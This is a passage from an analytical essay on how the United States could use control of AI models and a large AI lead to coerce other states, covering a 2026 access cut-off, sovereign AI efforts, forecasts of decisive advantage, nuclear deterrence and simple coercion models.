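Many governments first tried to regain access. The EU negotiated with the White House for access to a product that a private company had been ready to provide. At the G7 summit, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced models, according to The National (2026). Such a scheme would make allies more likely to keep access, but it would also let Washington cut them off by removing them from the list of partners.

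Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic in Europe (Abdullahi 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). European data centres alone would not have helped in June, because the US order applied to foreign users in any location and bound an American company regardless of where it kept its servers.

Governments also turned to domestic models. Macron promised more money for French AI, and other French politicians called for faster support for Mistral, the country's leading AI company. The cut-off strengthened the case for such projects, but much of this work began before June. France had announced €109 billion of AI investment in February 2025, and Switzerland released Apertus, an open model trained on its national supercomputer, that September. South Korea already had HyperCLOVA X, which a Korean company trained on the country's language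 and culture.

It is also hard to tell how independent sovereign AI projects are. Canada committed $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure, but American cloud companies still operate key facilities. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) cites a Stanford report which found that "sovereign AI" products from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often give a country control over where its data is stored but not over the underlying technology.

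Countries could share computing power instead of each building their own. In February 2025 France and the UAE agreed on a one-gigawatt data centre in France for Emirati use, with "virtual data embassies" in both countries. An article in Just Security proposes wider agreements, modelled on the International Energy Agency, in which governments guarantee one another's access. No such agreement exists yet, and one would protect members from being cut off by an outside supplier only if they also had good models of their own to share.

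Contracts offer more modest protection. HSF Kramer advises companies to review their agreements with suppliers and prepare for a sudden loss of service. Cohere, which sells AI that customers run on their own machines, goes further, arguing in Fortune (2026) that customers must be able to move a system to another cloud or their own premises and keep it running if an outside service shuts down. This advice is sound, though Cohere profits from it. A promise of uninterrupted service protects customers much less, because an American company will obey an export order whatever its contract says.

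### Whether each cut-off weakens the next

The columnist Ross Douthat warns in *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026) that if American models spread through every economy, the US government will be able to cut off access to them. Rohozinski expects restrictions to undermine themselves. He writes that each new American chip control strengthens the case for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

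The two views can be reconciled. Businesses may continue to buy the best American model because it earns them money every day and a cut-off seems unlikely, while their government can keep a weaker model ready for essential services. Dependence measured by users or sales would then deepen, but a threat could do less harm to the country's leaders. In the first version of the example above, the fallback lowered that harm from 30 to 8 without anyone giving up the American model beforehand.

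There is little evidence so far that governments are building good fallbacks for American AI models. Most of what they announced in June was funding or talks, which will take years to produce one. Anthropic's growth suggests that one short cut-off doesn't drive customers away. So over the next few years, American leverage over countries that rely on these models will probably grow faster than those countries can reduce it, although frequent cut-offs could reverse that.

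A future order may also affect Americans less. The June order shut out American users too, which gave American companies a reason to lobby against it. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If AI companies can tell which users are foreign, Washington will be able to cut off one country without cutting off Americans. That would make a threat against a single small state easier to carry out and therefore more credible.

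Like a chip ban, a threat to cut off AI models and cloud services would have little effect on the states that defy Washington most, because American sanctions already bar them from buying most of these services. If identity checks became stricter, North Koreans who use Claude to apply for jobs under false identities would probably just switch to open-weight models. Allies and partners such as Canada, Britain and the UAE have the most to lose, and they are also among American providers' best customers.

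## What a much larger AI lead would change

In late 2026 the United States led its nearest rivals in artificial intelligence by months, and its banks, navy and chip licences gave it more power over small states than its AI models did. Some writers expect a much larger lead, perhaps large enough for one country to dictate terms to the rest. They focus mostly on China and say little about how such a lead would affect states like Cuba or North Korea. They forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and superintelligence, which would do nearly all of it far better.

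### Forecasts of a decisive lead

The boldest forecast is in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from the 2024 series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves in an "intelligence explosion". Billions of automated scientists and engineers would then make a century of military progress in less than ten years.

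Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in AI could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition's technology was twenty or thirty years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people while killing 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. If the intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of a few months might be enough. The leader could shut down enemy forces by hacking them, threaten every opposing official with small drones, and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be fired. All this depends on secrecy as well as speed. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China could easily steal American companies' methods, or the models themselves, and that the companies had a year or two to stop it.

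The Gulf War shows how technology wins wars, but it is weak evidence that technology makes coercion work. Saddam Hussein refused American terms in 1991 and again in 2003, when he knew what American weapons could do.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sizes of lead. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its enemies without threatening their nuclear weapons, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would let it neutralize their nuclear weapons too, perhaps by locating submarines at sea, leaving rivals at its mercy. The smaller lead is easier to imagine. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million top programmers.

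But Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect anyone to gain a monopoly unopposed. Rivals that feared for their survival would sabotage the leader's AI projects, by hacking or even bombing data centres, and this threat should deter states from seeking a monopoly. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time and on sabotage staying fairly easy. A small state would struggle to carry out such an attack itself, but it would benefit if China or Russia could.

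A country might also pull ahead without threatening anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that economies have grown roughly exponentially, so countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative sizes. If AI workers can build more AI workers, growth may speed up as an economy gets bigger, and the largest economy would grow faster than the others. The others could respond by trading among themselves, so the leader would need to start with more than half of world output, and the United States has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold in the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent.

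This economic route depends even more on secrecy, because the leader has to stop its technology from spreading. Forethought doubts that the United States could do this. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, to German factories for example, and the new robots would end up in Germany. Banning such sales would make Americans poorer and might send the customers to Chinese companies. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* at the online forum LessWrong expected secrecy to become easier once AIs did the research, because no human would know enough to leak it. But buyers could still reverse-engineer whatever the leader sold.

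*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), modelled how an early AI lead could become permanent. In the model, two blocs compete in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Income from using AI buys more hardware, and wider use helps to improve the AI. Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations of assumptions. The gap tended to close in about a fifth of them. In 39 to 62 percent, depending mainly on how long the head start lasted, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years.

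These percentages reflect the range of assumptions and are not forecasts. One variable sets whether a technological lead shrinks or grows by itself, and Sytsma drew its value uniformly between −0.3 and 0.5. More than six in ten runs therefore assumed that a lead grows by itself, and those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. Sytsma also says that finding such an economic advantage is not a claim about coercive dominance. That caution is warranted, because American output is already about a thousand times North Korea's and North Korea still refuses to disarm.

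### Whether followers need to catch up

Technological leads have usually disappeared. RAND's newsletter on the same research, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cites Britain's lost monopoly on machinery and the United States' lost dominance in semiconductors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls on chips. The newsletter adds that a country can match a rival's models and still get less economic benefit from them, because that benefit also depends on chips, electricity and customers.

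Governments are also likely to copy a leading state's AI deliberately. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Chinese officials would probably make the same plans. CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically give a state power, because the state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives.

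Turning a lead in AI into military power could take years. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of an AI system that invents an excellent drone swarm. Somebody would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to reorganise around the new weapon, which involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Aschenbrenner would reply that robots could build the factories, though making the first robots would also require factories.

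Small states don't need to match the leader's technology. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with cheap weapons, and a slightly worse Chinese AI model is good enough for running a ministry.

This reasoning is weaker in cyber defence, where an older model is a real handicap. Knowing that the gap will probably close in five years also does not help a government that is threatened this year. Aschenbrenner's forecast requires only that the lead last long enough for someone to use it.

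### Nuclear weapons

Fearon thinks nuclear weapons would still protect the states that have them. To disarm an enemy, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment. That requires thousands of steps to work together, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. The defender can add decoys, disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, or move its missiles at random so that no computer could predict their movements. If missile defence became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities instead.

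He compares an ordinary war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him, so he can outbid a much stronger state.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike has always been possible in principle but far too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites could then detect submarines by their wakes, underwater drones could follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop any missiles that survived the strike. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which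 could make leaders more willing to order one. A state with this ability could credibly threaten to win almost any war.

Pimpale's cost example assumes a larger saving than he forecasts. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a tenfold saving on the interceptor only makes the costs equal. In his example, the interceptor's cost falls to $100,000, a hundredfold saving. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and administration make up between half and 70 percent of spending. Eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of two or three, so the rest of the saving has to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. He thinks parts could get much cheaper too, because much of their price covers design and testing.

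North Korea, too, is safe because nobody can promise a president that every missile will be found. Expense can't be what protects it, because the United States has a thousand times its output and could easily spend ten dollars for every North Korean dollar. But North Korea has fewer weapons and fewer places to hide them than Russia or China, so better sensors would reduce that uncertainty sooner.

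Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a government that feared a rival could disarm it might let more officers launch nuclear weapons, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. Either would make an accidental launch more likely. Goldstein and Salib think that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will win wars in places that nuclear powers don't consider vital, but will not rule the world.

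On that view, a large lead would matter most against states without nuclear weapons, such as Iran, Venezuela and Cuba, but it would also give those states a stronger reason to acquire such weapons. Fearon expects AGI to make biological and chemical weapons, and perhaps nuclear ones, easier to build, so some of these states might succeed.

### How a lead would affect each reason for refusing

A much larger AI lead would probably reduce a target's doubts about the leader's resolve more than other obstacles to coercion. If the leader could disable an army in a day without losing anyone, it would not need to convince the target that it could endure a long war. The target would also have little reason to hold out in the hope that the leader would stop after a few strikes, because those strikes would be enough.

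However, the target has to know about the lead. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the leading state keeps its methods secret, and revealing what it can do would help its targets prepare, much as making a specific cyber threat does. In the RAND volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI may be the most dangerous, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. A leading state might have to use its new weapons on one country before others believed in them.

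A large lead would make the leader's promises harder to believe. Forethought illustrates the problem with a hundred people who hold equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. The example is about whether the leader's own allies would trust it. Forethought thinks a shared ideology might hold those allies together, but a defiant state has no such tie to the leader.

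A fairly large AI lead could produce more refusals than a small one, while an overwhelming lead could eliminate them. In the earlier illustration of Sechser's model, the first threat failed 8 percent of the time. If AI reduced the coercer's cost of war to zero but the outcome of a war stayed somewhat uncertain, about 22 percent of first threats would fail. Once the coercer's chance of winning passed 98 percent, however, even a tough target, whose cost of war was 0.02, would gain nothing by fighting and would hand over everything.

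A demand for "everything" would include the leaders' own power. If Haun is right, leaders will refuse to give that up while they can still resist, so the lead would first have to take away their means of resisting. If it didn't, the stronger state would probably keep asking for more and meet the same resistance as before.

Whether a larger AI lead would remove a target's power to retaliate depends on which weapons the target has. Better systems would presumably find more of the mobile launchers that Iran kept in 2026, but even a few mines that stay hidden can frighten shipowners. Fearon also guesses that AGI would help defenders on land more than attackers, who have to leave cover and cross open ground.

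A defiant state's patrons would lose value only if the leader were also far ahead of them. If the United States were years ahead of Cuba and months ahead of China, China could still sell Cuba most of what it needed. If the United States were years ahead of both, it could defeat China's friends without much fear that China would help them, as Goldstein and Salib expect. China could still buy sanctioned oil, which requires no AI. But if the United States no longer depended on trade with China, it could punish the large Chinese banks it has so far left alone.

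### The example with a larger lead

In the earlier example, complying was worth 40 − 100*q* to leaders who valued their position at 100, where *q* was the chance of a ruinous second demand. Suppose an AI lead makes punishment for refusing almost certain (*r* = 0.95). If punishment leaves them at −25, refusing is worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 25, or −18.75. If AI also makes punishment worse, leaving them at −60, refusing is worth −52.

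| Result of punishment | Cost of the later demand | Leaders refuse only if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| −25 | 100 | 0.59 |
| −60 | 100 | 0.92 |
| −60 | 140 | 0.66 |

At −60, the leaders comply even if they think a ruinous second demand is 90 percent likely. This is the strongest reason to think a large lead would work. But tools that make punishment worse could also make the later demand worse. If the leaders would lose 140 from that demand, as in the last row, most of the coercer's gain disappears.

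The lead may also raise *q* itself. Until now, a superpower that wanted more from a small state has had to consider casualties, expense, fuel prices and the next election. Suppose the small state's leaders think there is a 95% chance that the superpower will want to make a second demand, but a two-thirds chance that these restraints will stop it. Then *q* is about 0.32, and the leaders comply at either level of punishment. If AI removes the restraints, *q* rises to 0.95, and the leaders refuse even when punishment would leave them at −60.

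*q* might not rise so far. In the experiment by Cebul and colleagues, greater power helped the coercer on balance, but respondents imagined a China that was stronger in only one region and a United States that could still defend itself. Nobody has tested how people judge the promises of a state that nothing can stop.

The leaders' choice in the last case is also very close. Refusing is worth −52 to them and complying −55, so slightly better terms would lead them to comply.

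### Making promises believable

Aschenbrenner suggests offering such an improvement. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he would have it promise China and other adversaries that it will not interfere in their affairs and will share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept limits on dangerous technology. He compares this to the help with nuclear power that countries got for agreeing not to build bombs.

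In the example, when punishment leaves the leaders at −25, they refuse once their distrust reaches 0.59. A benefit worth 20, delivered all at once, raises that threshold to 0.79. If the benefit arrives gradually and stops when the second demand comes, the threshold rises only to 0.66. A vaccine recipe or a finished power station is therefore a stronger assurance than access to an American AI model, which Washington could switch off.

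The timing of his offer is a problem because a leader's promises are least believable once it has already won, even though its threats are then most believable. Such a leader also has little reason to limit itself, and Pimpale doubts that it would sign an arms treaty that benefited only the weaker side. An earlier agreement would be easier to trust because the other side could still respond if the leader broke it.

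Sytsma's simulations suggest that chance could pass quickly. In them, a follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own, then tried to restrict the leader's technology and hardware. A medium-strength effort prevented a hundredfold gap in 6 percent of cases where AI progress sped up further AI progress, and in about two-thirds of cases where it did not.

Verification could also make the leader's punishments more predictable. Miles Brundage, also in the RAND volume, proposes that countries get advanced chips if auditors confirm that they meet safety standards, with a published scale of penalties for breaking those standards. A small state could then predict the penalty for a given breach. But his scheme relies on a coalition to enforce the rules, and a coalition that depended on the leader would struggle to punish the leader.

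Inspecting the leader's own AI would be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would see many secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make their military systems recognisably different from civilian ones. Inspectors could then identify a weapon more easily, but they still couldn't tell whom its owner would later use it against.

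Forethought mentions that AI might let states bind themselves but doesn't explain how. The leader could build military systems that will not attack a country that is keeping an agreement, and let outsiders test them. But it could retrain or replace those systems later, so other states could trust the promise only as much as they trusted the testing. The leader would also have to want the restriction, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes that doubtful.

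A dominant state's dependence on other countries may be a better guarantee that it will keep its agreements. Forethought expects that any country that did without foreign chip suppliers would suffer a massive loss of productivity in the short term. If Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers backed an agreement between the United States and a small state, the United States would have reason to hesitate before breaking it. However, those suppliers have usually gone along with Washington, and a country with enough AI engineers might eventually learn to do without them.

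The leader could also ask for less. A demand that leaves the target able to resist the next one, as Venezuela's oil law did, is easier to accept, but a state with a huge lead will be tempted to ask for more.

### Coercion or conquest

A strike that destroys a country's weapons is brute force, but threatening such a strike can be coercion if the country can avoid it by complying. Goldstein and Salib imagine a state that has become the only nuclear power and either demands tribute, which would be coercion, or annexes territory, which would not.

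Weak states would have reasons to act before the leader's advantage grew that large. Karl Mueller, in the RAND volume, notes that hacking, sabotage and assassination aimed at AI projects could stay secret, which makes them hard to deter by threatening retaliation. So conflict could move into the gray zone for some years while the lead was growing, even if the lead ended that conflict once it was large enough.

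A belief in a decisive lead could be dangerous even if it is wrong. In exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it an advantage wanted the United States to respond more aggressively. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues instead for making the United States resilient enough to survive whatever a rival develops. A country that trusted its defences would have less reason to strike first.

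Even if the leading state disarmed every other state, it would still need people in those states to run the ministries, pass laws and reveal where the uranium was. The United States avoided having to govern Venezuela itself by leaving the government in place under Delcy Rodríguez. Aschenbrenner expects robots that could police a whole population and never disobey. A state that had them would no longer need a local leader like Rodríguez, so it would have less reason to offer such a leader anything.
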